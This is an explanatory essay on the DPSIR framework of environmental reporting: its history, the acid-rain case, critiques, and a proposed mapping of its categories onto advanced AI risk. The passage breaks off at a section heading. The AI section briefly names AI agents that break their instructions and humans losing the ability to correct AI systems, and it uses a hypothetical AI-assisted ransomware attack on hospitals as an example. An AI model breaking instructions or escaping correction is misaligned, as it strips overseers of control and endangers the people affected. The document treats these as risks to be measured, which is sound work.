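# Using the DPSIR Framework of Environmental Reporting to Monitor Advanced AI Risk

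## What DPSIR is and how environmental agencies use it

DPSIR (drivers, pressures, state, impacts and responses) is a framework for organising environmental reports. Agencies that use it sort their indicators under these five headings, which run from the economic activity behind a problem to what governments and others do about it. An indicator is a quantity that people measure and report as evidence about something larger that they cannot measure directly. The European Environment Agency (EEA), the European Union body that gathers and publishes environmental data, has used DPSIR since the 1990s, and many national agencies use it or something similar.

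The same structure might organise regular reports on the risks of advanced AI. Those risks include misuse, in which people use capable AI systems to cause serious harm, such as cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them. They also include large-scale social harm, which can happen without misuse or loss of control, for instance when a society hands over so many decisions to AI that it can no longer make them itself. Nobody appears to have published a full application of DPSIR to advanced AI, so evidence about what the structure is good for has to come from environmental reporting.

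### From stress-response statistics to DPSIR

DPSIR grew out of a stress-response system for environmental statistics that Anthony Friend and David Rapport, two scientists at Statistics Canada, devised in the late 1970s. *Frameworks for Environmental Assessment and Indicators at the EEA* (Stanners, Bosch and colleagues, 2007) describes how they started from the way ecosystems behave. They separated the stress on an ecosystem from its state, and both from its response, such as the algal bloom that follows when too many nutrients reach a lake. "Response" therefore included natural reactions as well as human ones.

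That changed when the system reached the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. To make the idea acceptable there, its promoters dropped the ecosystem's response and kept only society's. The resulting pressure-state-response model was narrower but far easier to use in policy, since it now started with human activities and ended with actions people could take. In the mid-1990s the United Nations Commission on Sustainable Development adopted a variant, driving force-state-response, which replaced "pressure" with a wider term to cover social and economic trends, including welcome ones.

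Statistical offices were already working with five categories, and computer modelling made these more precise. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria and at RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, were building models that ran from economic activity to environmental damage, which needed separate variables for each step. In 1995 RIVM proposed the five-part scheme to the EEA as the basis for the Agency's assessments, and the management board accepted it. RIVM also published a framework for global environmental reporting with the UN Environment Programme that year.

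The choice was partly political. In its early years the Agency came under pressure to report only on the "state of the environment", which would have kept it out of transport, energy and farming policy. According to Stanners and colleagues, who wrote as EEA staff, DPSIR gave the Agency a justification for reporting on drivers and responses as well.

### The five categories and the measures between them

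The Agency's standard account of the framework is *Environmental indicators* (Smeets and Weterings, 1999), a short technical report by two researchers at the Dutch institute TNO. It describes a causal chain in which social and economic developments put pressure on the environment and change its state. The changed state affects health, ecosystems and materials, and these impacts may lead society to respond. A response can act on the drivers, or directly on the state or the impacts. The table gives condensed definitions and examples from the report.

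| Category | What its indicators describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Social, demographic and economic developments, with the changes in lifestyle, consumption and production that go with them | Number of cars in Oslo |
| Pressures | Releases of substances and of physical or biological agents; use of resources and land | Carbon dioxide emissions by sector; land used for roads |
| State | Quantity and quality of physical, biological and chemical phenomena in an area | Temperature; fish stocks; phosphorus in lakes |
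| Impacts | Effects of a changed state on health, the availability of resources and biodiversity | Birds contaminated with spilled oil; damage to forests |
| Responses | Attempts by governments, groups and individuals to prevent, compensate, ameliorate or adapt to changes | Share of cars with catalytic converters; recycling rates; environmental spending |

State and impact indicators are not clearly separated. Temperature is a state indicator in the table, yet Smeets and Weterings also list a rise in temperature among the impacts of air pollution, as a step leading to higher sea levels and species loss. Stanners and colleagues offer a more usable rule, which is that an impact indicator describes the relevance of a change in state, often by comparing it with a threshold. Under this rule, the concentration of a chemical in tap water would be a state indicator, and the share of the population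 whose water fails the quality standard would be an impact indicator.

Figures for the five categories don't show why one changed when another did, so Smeets and Weterings also place measures on the links between categories. The measures between drivers and pressures are eco-efficiency and emission factors. An emission factor is the amount of a pollutant released per unit of activity. For example, a hypothetical power station burns 1 million tonnes of coal a year, and the coal is 2% sulphur by weight, so it contains 20,000 tonnes of sulphur. Sulphur dioxide weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it, so the station emits up to 40,000 tonnes of the gas, and the emission factor is 0.04 tonnes per tonne of coal. If the owner fits equipment that removes 90% of the gas, the factor drops to 0.004 and the pressure to 4,000 tonnes, although the driver, demand for electricity, has not changed.

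Pathway and dispersion models connect pressures to the state by calculating where a released substance travels and what concentration it reaches. Dose-response relations connect the state to impacts by estimating the harm from a given exposure, including any threshold below which no harm occurs. Whether impacts lead to a response depends on how people perceive and value them, so the framework connects the two with risk assessments and estimates of the costs of acting and of not acting. Measures of effectiveness relate the response to what it was supposed to change. The links also reveal delays. Stanners and colleagues give the example of plotting the nutrients that farms release against nitrate levels in surface water, which shows how long natural processes take and what effects past releases may still have.

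Smeets and Weterings also sort indicators by the question a policymaker wants answered. Descriptive indicators are used to answer "What is happening?" and are plain measurements of any of the five categories. Performance indicators are used to answer "Does it matter?" and show how far a measurement is from a target, which serves as the reference value. Smeets and Weterings warn that official targets are often negotiated compromises and rarely mark the level the environment can sustain. When they wrote, there was little experience with reference values based on that level.

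Efficiency indicators, such as fuel used per passenger mile or emissions per unit of gross domestic product (GDP), answer the question "Are we improving?" Total pollution can rise even as efficiency improves, if activity grows faster, and Stanners and colleagues advise agencies to plot pollution and activity as separate lines instead of reporting only their ratio. Answering "Are we on the whole better off?" would need a total welfare indicator, a sort of green GDP, which the Agency left outside its work programme. By 2007 its staff had added policy effectiveness indicators, which answer "Are the measures working?" Their example is a chart that links the fall in sulphur dioxide from power stations to the technical measures behind it. They note that these indicators take a lot of data and expert knowledge to produce.

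Smeets and Weterings reviewed state-of-the-environment reports from 17 European countries in an inventory they finished in the summer of 1997. Every report contained descriptive indicators, most often of drivers, pressures and state, followed by responses. Impact indicators were the rarest and appeared only for a few issues, such as pollution and health, damage to forests and disturbance by noise. Efficiency indicators were fairly common, and performance indicators less so. National agencies therefore reported least on the harm done and the distance from an acceptable level, the two things a minister might ask about first. The most common performance indicator concerned acidification, for which agencies compared emissions and deposition with a reference value called the critical load.

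### Acid rain in Europe

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from burning fuel, turn into acids in the air and come down with rain or snow. The driver was industrial growth and the energy it needed, much of which came from coal. In the "Black Triangle", where Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia met, the fuel was high-sulphur brown coal. The pressure was sulphur dioxide, and European emissions peaked around 1980 to 1990, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). In an early response during the 1960s and 1970s, power companies built taller chimneys, which cleaned the air nearby but made matters worse for other countries by sending the sulphur further.

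In 1967, when most officials still thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén showed that rain and surface waters had become markedly more acid over the previous decade, and blamed emissions from all over Europe. The OECD's air pollution committee was sceptical until the Swedish delegate pointed out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Eleven countries then joined a project to measure and model the transport of sulphur, and its 1977 report concluded that emissions in each European country measurably affected the air in others. The modellers also drew up tables, later known as blame matrices, that show how much of the pollution landing in each country comes from each of the others. In DPSIR terms, the dispersion models behind these tables link pressure to state.

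The state that mattered most was the acidity of lakes, measured as pH, where lower values mean more acid. Fish species have fairly sharp pH limits. In a simple example of a dose-response relation, roach are common in Swedish lakes with a pH above 6 and die out below 5.5, according to *Assessing anthropogenic impact on boreal lakes with historical fish species distribution data*. In Loch Fleet in Scotland, the mean pH had fallen to 4.4 by 1984. *Impacts of acidification on brown trout Salmo trutta populations* reports that trout eggs and fry placed in the loch that year could not survive. The water was also low in calcium and high in dissolved aluminium.

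Fish population counts measure the impact. *Assessment of damage to fish populations in Norwegian lakes due to acidification* (Hesthagen, Berger and Sevaldrud, 1999) estimated that acid water had wiped out 9,630 populations of the six most common species in Norwegian lakes and reduced another 5,405. Outlining the affected area by hand gave 1,417 square kilometres in 1940 and 51,530 in 1990. A second method, based on a damage index for each square of a grid, gave 84,166 square kilometres in 1990, a quarter of the country's land. Such a large gap between one team's estimates for the same year suggests why impact indicators were scarce.

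What turned these measurements into policy was the critical load: the largest deposition of a pollutant that an ecosystem can take without significant harm, as far as present knowledge goes. The European Environment Agency's *Effects of air pollution on European ecosystems* (2014) sets out the calculation. For a forest, analysts first choose what they want to protect, say the growth of the trees. They link it to a chemical criterion in the soil, such as the ratio of nutrients like calcium to aluminium, which is toxic to roots, and fix a limit for that ratio, for instance 1. A soil model then gives the deposition that would bring the soil to the limit. That deposition is the critical load, and the exceedance is whatever actual deposition comes to above it:

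exceedance = deposition − critical load (where the result is positive)

Critical loads differ from place to place because a lake on granite in Norway tolerates much less acid than one on limestone. Analysts can map these loads and summarize the results for a continent in one figure, the share of ecosystem area where deposition exceeds the critical load.

The response came in stages, beginning in 1979, when European and North American countries signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. Their first sulphur protocol, in 1985, required a flat cut of at least 30% between 1980 and 1993, regardless of where the sulphur landed or what damage it did. In 1988 the parties decided to base the next negotiations on critical loads. For the 1994 protocol, they used a model that started from a desired improvement in ecosystems and calculated the cheapest combination of national cuts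 that would achieve it. As a result, countries whose sulphur did the most damage had to make larger cuts.

The European Environment Agency's (EEA) modelled estimates show that deposition exceeded the critical load for acidity on 43% of the ecosystem area of today's EU countries and the United Kingdom in 1980. *Air pollution still harms ecosystems* (Ågren) reports that this share fell to 37% in 1990, 18% in 2000 and 7% in 2010. For 2022, the EEA (2024) reports exceedances in 3.3% of Europe's land ecosystems, a slightly different area. Sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe have fallen by at least 80% from their peak.

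The protocols were not the only cause of the improvement. Grennfelt and colleagues note that emissions in eastern Europe hardly fell until communist governments and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990, and the EEA also lists industrial decline and the closure of old power plants among the causes. The steepest drop in the series, during the 1990s, coincides with both that collapse and the second protocol, so their effects cannot be separated by timing alone. Low exceedance also doesn't mean that the lakes have recovered. *Reduced Acid Deposition Leads to a New Start for Brown Trout* (Lund, Garmo and colleagues, 2018) found that fish in Norway have recovered more slowly than the water chemistry.

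Even so, the indicators served policy unusually well, for several reasons. Long records already existed when they were needed. Odén relied on a rain-sampling network that the Swedish scientist Hans Egnér had founded in 1947 to measure how much fertiliser crops received from the air. The blame matrices showed each government how much pollution it sent to its neighbours and how much it received from them. Critical loads were developed after both industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis for emission control, according to Jan Nilsson, the Swedish expert who led the work. Scientists were doubtful at first but came round through a series of workshops with policymakers. Each country prepared its own maps and could check the data in the model, which made the results harder to dismiss. A separate protocol of 1984 secured money for the atmospheric monitoring. The programmes that tracked damage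 to forests and waters never had such stable funding, and Grennfelt and colleagues report that those programmes' data are harder to obtain and less standardised as a result.

Good measurements of acid rain had drawn little response before Odén. The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described acid rain around Manchester in 1852. The ecologist Eville Gorham worked out much of its effect on lakes between 1955 and 1963, but said his work met a "thundering silence". Odén published in a national newspaper, and the Swedish government took the matter to the OECD within weeks.

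The problem was also easier to tackle because most of the damage came from a single substance, it came from large chimneys that inspectors could count, and engineers knew how to remove it. Nitrogen is covered by the same convention and monitoring network and has its own critical loads, but it comes from farms as well as from engines and power stations, and it has several effects at once. In 2022 nitrogen deposition still exceeded the critical load on 73% of the EU's ecosystem area, and the area affected had shrunk by only 13% since 2005. *CCE Status Report 2026* (Geupel, Plha and colleagues, 2026) describes how the convention's mapping centre now uses critical loads for nitrogen in the revision of its latest protocol. A sound reference value is evidently not enough when there are many sources and their owners resist.

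Acid rain also shows how demand for indicators shifts as a policy matures. Stanners and colleagues observe that state and impact indicators matter most while people are still deciding whether there is a problem. One of the best-known cases they cite is the disappearance of fish from Scandinavian lakes. Once governments accept the problem, they want figures on drivers and pressures, because they can influence those. State indicators become important again at the end, for checking recovery. An agency that collected only the indicators in demand at the time would lack earlier years of data when demand shifted.

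### How the Agency reports today

The founding regulation of the European Environment Agency (EEA) requires it to report on the state of Europe's environment every five years. The seventh edition since 1995, *Europe's environment 2025*, came out on 29 September 2025. It uses data from 38 countries, and more than 600 national institutions contribute to the work behind it. The edition has three parts: a main report of about 200 pages, 35 thematic briefings, and country profiles that the countries write themselves.

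The DPSIR chain is easy to find in the main report, the European Environment Agency's *Europe's environment and climate* (2025), although the chapters do not follow the order of the five letters. On biodiversity, for example, the Agency names production and consumption as the driver, above all the food system. The pressures include land-use change, over-exploitation and pollution. For the state, the Agency reports that more than 80% of protected habitats are in poor or bad condition. For the impact on people, it estimates that close to three-quarters of businesses in the euro area depend critically on ecosystem services such as water supply and pollination. The responses include protected areas, which covered 26.1% of EU land in 2022, though the Agency notes that designating an area does not guarantee effective protection.

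Each thematic briefing from the European Environment Agency assesses the trend over the past 10 to 15 years, the outlook for the next 10 to 15, and the prospects of meeting EU policy targets for 2030 and 2050. The Agency gives the past trend and the outlook each a colour for improving, mixed or deteriorating. Experts choose the colour by weighing the indicators together with other evidence, and the Agency's *Thematic briefings* (2025) state that the choice is not based on a statistical method. Every briefing also rates how robust the underlying knowledge is.

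To fill the five-year gap, the Agency publishes a yearly scoreboard of 28 headline indicators, each paired with an EU target. According to Recycling Magazine's *Challenging outlook for meeting long-term objectives*, the outlook in the third scoreboard had worsened since the previous year for three indicators and improved for none.

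## Whether the DPSIR chain describes real causes

The five categories of DPSIR read like a causal chain, in which each leads to the next. This reading mixes the claim that DPSIR is a set of headings, under which an agency can sort its indicators and notice what is missing, with the claim that it is a model of how a problem comes about. Anyone who wants to use DPSIR in a new field, such as AI risk, needs to keep the two claims apart, because the headings are easier to copy than the causal knowledge.

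In a filing system, two people with the same indicator should put it under the same heading, and an empty heading should point to a real gap in coverage. A causal model must provide much more: which variables affect which, in what direction, by how much and after what delay. It should also yield predictions that could turn out wrong, such as how the fish in a lake would fare if farmers used a third less fertiliser.

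Even people who work with DPSIR mostly present it as a way to organise information, not as a description of real causes. Stanners and colleagues say such frameworks help to organise information and avoid gaps, though they also call DPSIR an "analytical framework". *The DPSWR Social-Ecological Accounting Framework* (Cooper, 2012), which revises DPSIR for European marine research, notes that such frameworks can support models but are not meant to be models. *An analysis of risks for biodiversity under the DPSIR framework* (Maxim, Spangenberg and O'Connor, 2009) accepts DPSIR as a way to structure communication between scientists and the users of their information, but calls it "inappropriate as an analytical tool".

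The modest claim also has problems. Niemeijer and de Groot (2008), in *A conceptual framework for selecting environmental indicator sets*, compared the indicators that the EEA and the OECD had chosen for ozone layer depletion. The two bodies had similar selection criteria and many of the same member countries, but no indicators in common. To track ozone itself, the OECD used levels over selected cities, while the EEA used the March average. The OECD worked with pressure-state-response and the EEA with DPSIR, which may explain some of the difference, but neither had documented how it got from its framework to its indicators.

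### Chains and networks

Niemeijer and de Groot's main objection is that DPSIR reports arrange indicators in parallel chains, one for each environmental issue. In reality the chains cross, because one pressure has several effects and one effect has several causes. Nobody can therefore attribute a change at the end of a chain to the driver at its beginning without first accounting for the other causes.

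Their example is nitrogen fertiliser and the life in surface water next to Dutch farmland. A simplified network, loosely based on theirs and with some links added for illustration, might look like this:

- demand for crops → fertiliser use → nitrogen and phosphorus in the water → more algae → less oxygen → fewer fish
- demand for crops → pesticide use → toxic substances in the water → fewer fish
- less oxygen → more phosphorus from the lake bed → more algae
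- fewer fish → public concern → limits on fertiliser → less fertiliser use

A single DPSIR chain would contain the first line and the last. In the second line, demand for crops raises both fertiliser and pesticide use, so fish could decline as nitrogen rises even if nitrogen did them no harm. The third line is a feedback within the lake that can keep it full of algae for years after farmers have cut back on fertiliser. DPSIR diagrams include the feedback from society's response, but not this one. The first line also contains an interaction. Algae need both nitrogen and phosphorus, so where phosphorus is scarce, extra nitrogen may change little. The effect of one pressure then depends on the level of another, and no fixed number can describe it.

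Niemeijer and de Groot propose that analysts draw such a network before choosing indicators, and look for the nodes where many arrows meet. Fish numbers lie at the end of several paths, so they are a good measure of the water's overall condition but a poor guide to any one cause. Bird numbers are an even poorer guide, since they also depend on nesting sites and, for migratory species, on conditions far away.

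An analyst who wants to isolate the effect of nitrogen has two options. The first is to keep fish as the indicator and also measure the rival causes, using what Niemeijer and de Groot call correction indicators. They rule out sediment because the Netherlands is flat and has little erosion, and temperature because long-term changes are probably gradual enough to ignore, which leaves phosphorus and toxic substances to measure. The second option is to move back along the network to a node that only nitrogen affects, the nitrogen concentration in the water. This needs fewer indicators but gives less information about the damage. It also works only because their network is limited to crop production. Near a town, sewage would add nitrogen as well.

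Defenders of DPSIR usually reply that it was never really a chain. A 2022 post on the research blog Integration and Implementation Insights argued that although people often present DPSIR as a line or a circle, it resembles a complex web, and pressures often fall through a mixture of policy and changes in the driving forces. Defenders who say this accept that a simple chain misdescribes the causes, and readers will still see a chain unless the report shows the web. But drawing the web can take a lot of work. Patrício, Elliott and colleagues (2016), in *DPSIR*, a review of marine and coastal research, mention a European project that identified more than 4,000 potential chains linking economic sectors, pressures and parts of the ecosystem in regional seas. Each arrow in the web also remains a hypothesis until someone finds evidence for it.

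### Blurred categories and uncertainty

The border between state and impact was already unclear in the EEA's 1999 typology. Cooper also objects that the EEA defined drivers and pressures as "developments", which suggests that only changes count, yet steady fertiliser use can keep damaging a lake for decades. Cooper counts four variables in the fertiliser case: demand for farm produce, fertiliser use, the nutrients available in the water, and the resulting algal growth. DPSIR has only three categories for them. If an agency treats demand and fertiliser use as one driver, its readers cannot see whether farmers have learned to grow more with less fertiliser. If it leaves out the nutrients, readers cannot see whether less of the fertiliser is reaching the water.

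Researchers classify the same things differently. A well-known global map of human impact on the oceans by Halpern and colleagues (2008) listed 17 human "drivers". *And DPSIR begat DAPSI(W)R(M)!*, by Elliott, Burdon and colleagues (2017), reclassified seven of them as activities, such as kinds of fishing, and the other ten as pressures, such as pollutants.

Maxim and colleagues argue that a chain of arrows makes environmental and social systems look deterministic. These systems have several kinds of cause, many of them poorly understood, so describing them in this form "inevitably downplays the uncertainty". *Ecosystem services in coupled social–ecological systems* also reports their observation that most publications count only human factors as drivers. This leaves out natural variation, which may explain part of a trend.

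"Inevitably" seems too strong. An agency can print error ranges, and the EEA already rates the robustness of the knowledge behind each of its thematic briefings. But a rating for a whole briefing doesn't show which arrow in the chain is weak. For example, the evidence that sulphur dioxide crosses borders was much firmer than the estimates of how much of Norway had lost fish, and a single grade for "acid rain" would have hidden that difference.

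### Whose view of the problem

Two other objections are political, and they apply to the filing system as much as to the causal model. *Discursive biases of the environmental research framework DPSIR* (Svarstad, Petersen and colleagues, 2008) describes four groups' views of biodiversity. Preservationists want strict protection of nature. Supporters of a "win-win" approach want protection that also benefits local people. Traditionalists put local people first and reject outside intervention. "Prometheans" see little harm in environmental change and think conservation itself causes trouble.

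What counts as an impact depends on what people value. When DPSIR is applied to biodiversity, economic activity is usually the pressure, the loss of species and habitats is the impact, and protection is the response. Preservationists can accept this classification, but a Promethean would class the protected area as a pressure. Svarstad and colleagues conclude that DPSIR reproduces the position of whoever applies it rather than producing neutral knowledge.

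Tscherning, Helming and colleagues (2012), in *Does research applying the DPSIR framework support decision making?*, reply that researchers can let the people concerned define the categories and can include several accounts of the problem. This answers part of the objection, since an agency can list lost livelihoods among the impacts, but it doesn't settle what to do when two groups want the same item under different headings.

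In *Applying DPSIR to Sustainable Development*, Carr, Wingard and colleagues (2007) object to the way DPSIR ranks people. As Tscherning and colleagues summarise the objection, analysts mostly look for drivers and responses at national or global level and overlook the informal actions of many local people, which can together change drivers and pressures too. Local people then appear as sources of pressure or as victims, and governments and international bodies as the ones who respond. Carr and colleagues expect development policy built on such an analysis to reproduce existing inequalities.

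The official definition of a response includes the actions of groups and individuals, so the omission looks more like a habit of analysts than a rule of DPSIR. Carr and colleagues disagree and blame the framework's structure, though they accept that DPSIR can be useful for local analysis. A project in northern Ghana by Agyemang and colleagues (2007), which Tscherning and colleagues describe, supports the more hopeful view. Researchers mapped the loss of vegetation from satellite images, then used participatory methods to fill in the other categories. Local informants named small-scale mining, quarrying and scrub burning as the main pressures. The drivers included poverty, migration and the government's own policies for economic transformation.

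### Putting numbers on a link

Analysts can try to quantify each link. For the one between drivers and pressures, a well-known tool is the Kaya identity, which the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya proposed around 1990 for carbon dioxide:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

Population and income are drivers, and emissions are the pressure. The other two factors belong to the link between the drivers and the pressure, like the emission factor of the coal-fired power station described earlier. The table follows a hypothetical country over ten years.

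| Factor | Start | After ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 52.5 million | 1.05 |
| Income per person | $40,000 | $48,000 | 1.20 |
| Energy per dollar of income | 5 megajoules | 4 megajoules | 0.80 |
| Carbon dioxide per megajoule | 60 grams | 51 grams | 0.85 |
| Emissions | 600 million tonnes | 514 million tonnes | 0.86 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 1.05 × 1.20 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.857, a fall of about 14%. With the last two factors unchanged, the same formula gives 756 million tonnes. This calculation alone does not show that growth caused an increase of 156 million tonnes, or that efficiency and cleaner energy then caused a reduction of 242 million.

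The identity cannot support that conclusion, because it is true by definition. Income per person is total income divided by population, energy per dollar is total energy divided by total income, and so on, so multiplying the factors cancels everything except emissions. The equation would still hold if the number of dentists replaced population and income per dentist replaced income per person, but that would not show that dentists cause emissions.

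The factors may also affect one another. Suppose that people spend more on services that need little energy as they grow richer, so that every 1% rise in income lowers energy per dollar by about 0.5%. A 20% rise in income would then raise emissions by about 10%, not 20%. To find out whether this happens, researchers need evidence from outside the identity, such as a comparison of similar countries whose incomes grew at different rates. The identity is useful for showing which factor changed, and so where to look for a cause.

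Links further along the chain need models that researchers can check against measurements, as they did for the transport of sulphur across Europe. Such work is uncommon in the DPSIR literature. Patrício and colleagues found that most links between pressures, state changes and impacts remained conceptual and unquantified. One study they cite, by Cook and colleagues (2014), combined conceptual models with expert opinion to compare the effects of 12 pressures on 11 ecosystem states and 11 ecosystem services. Expert scores help to set priorities, but they record what experts believe about a link and can't replace measurements of it.

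### Revised versions

Patrício and colleagues counted 25 frameworks in the DPSIR family. Three show what users found missing.

The World Health Organization developed DPSEEA (driving force, pressure, state, exposure, effect, action) in the early 1990s. It places exposure between the state of the environment and its effect on health, because pollution harms only the people who come into contact with it. For example, the state might be well water containing 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre. Someone who drinks two litres of it a day takes in 20 micrograms, while a neighbour with another water supply takes in none from the well. Hambling, Weinstein and Slaney (2011), in *A Review of Frameworks for Developing Environmental Health Indicators for Climate Change*, compared 11 frameworks and judged DPSEEA the most suitable for tracking the health effects of climate change, partly because it shows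 many points at which authorities can intervene. They also report criticism that it works less well for natural hazards and misleads when people read it as a straight line instead of the web its developers intended.

Cooper proposed DPSWR (driver, pressure, state, welfare, response) to separate harm to nature from harm to people. It puts all ecological change under state and only the consequences for people under welfare. This makes it possible to compare the benefit people get from farming with the losses people suffer from the damage it does, such as smaller catches for fishermen, a comparison that DPSIR obscured. Cooper first called the human side "impact", but natural scientists on the project kept using the word for ecosystems as well, so he renamed the category.

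DAPSI(W)R(M) stands for drivers, activities, pressures, state changes, impacts on welfare, and responses as measures. Elliott and colleagues define drivers as basic human needs, such as food, and add activities as the things people do to meet them. Pressures come from the activities rather than the needs themselves. For example, beam trawling for food scrapes the seabed, but regulators can change the gear or close an area for part of the year, so an activity need not lead to a pressure. Adding "measures" fixes less, because the word mainly aligns the framework with European Union directives.

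The next table sorts Cooper's fertiliser example. The last column is an illustration that applies Elliott and colleagues' definitions to it.

| Item | DPSIR | DPSWR | DAPSI(W)R(M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for farm produce | Driver | Underlying driver | Driver (need for food) |
| Fertiliser use | Driver or pressure | Immediate driver | Activity |
| Nutrients in the water | Pressure or state | Pressure | Pressure |
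| Growth of algae and loss of fish | State or impact | State | State change |
| Lost income from fishing | Impact | Welfare | Impact on welfare |

The revised schemes classify items more clearly, because fewer items could go under two headings, but they don't supply the missing evidence about causes. Elliott and colleagues address crossing chains by linking several cycles, one for each use of the sea, so the scheme can show trawling and sand extraction leading to the same pressure on the seabed. They also separate pressures that a manager can control from those that come from outside, such as climate change.

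However, each new version of DPSIR makes studies harder to compare. In *Next generation application of DPSIR for sustainable policy implementation*, Carnohan, Trier and colleagues (2023) warn that creating more versions may limit the framework's impact. They would rather keep it flexible and use standard definitions, quantitative methods, explicit treatment of uncertainty and repeated rounds of analysis.

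### Whether DPSIR studies helped decisions

A framework could be poor science and still be useful to a minister. Tscherning and colleagues tried to find out whether DPSIR helps decision-makers by reviewing 21 studies published between 2003 and 2009. Eight involved stakeholders, such as residents or outside experts, in defining the categories. Nine offered decision-makers a choice of options, often through scenarios. Most addressed government in some way, but fewer than half named a particular authority or policy process. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the results, because they had only the published articles.

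They nevertheless concluded that DPSIR is useful for supporting decisions. They based this partly on their experience with SENSOR, a four-year European project on land use in which about 80 researchers worked with policymakers. The policymakers wanted to compare scenarios, such as keeping or abolishing the EU's farm subsidies, rather than have researchers prescribe responses. DPSIR gave people from many disciplines a common way to set out these scenarios. This is good evidence that DPSIR helps people work together, though it comes from members of the project and does not show that DPSIR changed any decision.

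Later reviews do not fill the gap. Patrício and colleagues examined 152 publications and classed about 45% as conceptual, meaning they discussed or outlined the framework without applying it to a real case. Of the 26 that dealt only with the open marine environment, eight contained a concrete case study. Patrício and colleagues also cite a review by Lewison and colleagues (2016), in which only eight of 24 coastal studies actively engaged decision-makers or citizens.

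Acid rain is the clearer case of causal analysis that shaped policy, but DPSIR had little to do with it. Governments agreed on the 1994 sulphur protocol a year before RIVM proposed the five categories to the EEA.

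## What the five categories would mean for advanced AI

To apply DPSIR to AI, an agency must first decide what takes the place of the environment. The obvious choice is society, meaning the people, companies (including AI developers), public bodies and infrastructure that AI systems affect. AI systems then take the place of the pollutant. The most important here are general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and agents, which use such models to plan and act towards a goal with little supervision.

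The published use of DPSIR closest to advanced AI is Liu, Han and Yang's *Measurement Mode of Smart Government based on DPSIR Model*, which builds indicators for "smart government", meaning public administration that relies on data and digital technology. Those indicators were meant to rate progress with the technology rather than its dangers. The definitions in the table are therefore only an illustration, and no agency has adopted them.

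| Category | Definition for AI | Examples of indicators | What does not belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Social and economic forces behind the building and use of AI | Investment in AI companies; demand for cheaper office work | The release of a new model (a pressure) |
| Pressures | The AI systems that people build and put to use, with their number, capabilities and tendencies | Number of agents running; length of task they can complete; how often they break instructions | Carbon dioxide from data centres |
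| State | How exposed, dependent and well defended society is, and how far people keep control | Share of hospitals with outdated software; share of users who check AI output; time needed to stop a faulty agent | The best score on an AI test (a pressure) |
| Impacts | Harm or loss that follows from a changed state | Deaths; money stolen; days of hospital care lost | An agent that breaks its instructions in a laboratory (evidence about pressure) |
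| Responses | What governments, companies and others do to reduce any of the above | Incident-reporting laws; limits on who can use a model; programmes to repair software | A subsidy for AI chip factories (a driver) |

The five DPSIR categories apply to measurements rather than to the things being measured. The European Environment Agency assigns each of its 225 indicators to a DPSIR category, and farming appears in more than one because the surplus of nutrients on farmland is a pressure and the area under organic farming is a response. Measurements of a single AI system can likewise fall into several categories.

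The categories exclude carbon dioxide from data centres because it is a pressure on the natural environment and belongs in an environmental report. *Expert Assessment* (2025) covers that subject with a three-level framework that runs from structural conditions, through mechanisms that amplify risk, to impacts. A chip subsidy is a government policy on AI, but it does not count as a response because its purpose is to get more AI built. A tax on training very large models would be a response because its purpose is to slow a driver down. Smeets and Weterings call such measures "negative driving forces".

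Use of an AI system counts as a pressure, while dependence on it counts as part of the state. If two hospitals use the same agent to manage their beds, they are under the same pressure. But if only one has kept staff who can do the job by hand, their states differ.

Impacts are defined more strictly here than in environmental reporting. A figure stays under state until somebody has suffered harm or loss, even if it has passed an official limit. Loss of control is harder to classify. Weakened oversight is a state because people can still restore it, but if they permanently lose the ability to correct systems that run something important, that loss is itself an impact, even before anyone gets hurt.

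### An AI-assisted cyberattack

Suppose criminals use AI agents to break into hospital networks and lock the patient records. The drivers include the criminals' hope of profit and competition between companies to sell agents that can write and repair software, skills that are also useful to an attacker. The pressure comes from the agents and depends on how good they are at finding weaknesses, how many people can use them and how often they refuse to help with a crime. The state is the condition of the hospitals, such as the age of their software, the quality of their backups and how long staff can work without the records. Impacts include cancelled operations, deaths and the cost of recovery. Responses include limits on access to the most capable agents, money for new hospital software and police cooperation across borders.

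*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the middle of this chain in more detail. Its steps are development, diffusion (the system becomes available to users), use, initial harm and impact. The first three belong under pressure. The initial harm, here the break-in, fits best under state, because a hospital with an intruder in its network is in a worse condition but may still expel the intruder before any patient suffers.

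Bernardi and colleagues use the chain to sort interventions. "Capability-modifying" interventions change which systems exist or who can get them. The rest are adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given level of capability and diffusion. Adaptation takes three forms: avoidance makes harmful use harder or costlier, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples include, in the same order, international agreements to prosecute attackers, AI tools that detect and repair weaknesses, and backup power for hospitals.

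In DPSIR terms, most adaptation improves the state while the pressure stays the same. A hypothetical country shows why a report needs to cover both pressure and state. In one year, criminals attack 100 hospitals and succeed at 10% of them, and each of those ten hospitals loses five days of normal care, for a total of 50 days. Two years later, cheaper AI agents have raised the number of attacks to 300. But the hospitals have replaced old software and practised working on paper, so only 2% of attacks succeed and each disrupts care for three days, for a total of 18 days. The number of attacks has tripled, but the harm has fallen by almost two-thirds. A report limited to AI capabilities would have shown only a growing danger, while one limited to harm would have left out the hospitals' dependence on defences they must keep up.

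These figures do not prove that the new software worked. The success rate also depends on the attackers' skill, and the extra attackers may have been less competent. To measure the defences separately, an agency could hire the same team of testers to attack a sample of hospitals each year with the same tools. Attribution would still be difficult because, as Bernardi and colleagues observe, AI's role in causing harm is often far more indirect and diffuse than the causes of climate change or smoking-related disease.

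The chain begins with development, so it leaves out companies' reasons for developing AI. It is a tool for finding interventions. It includes no estimates of how likely its examples are, and nobody has yet quantified its links.

### Whether capability is a pressure or a state

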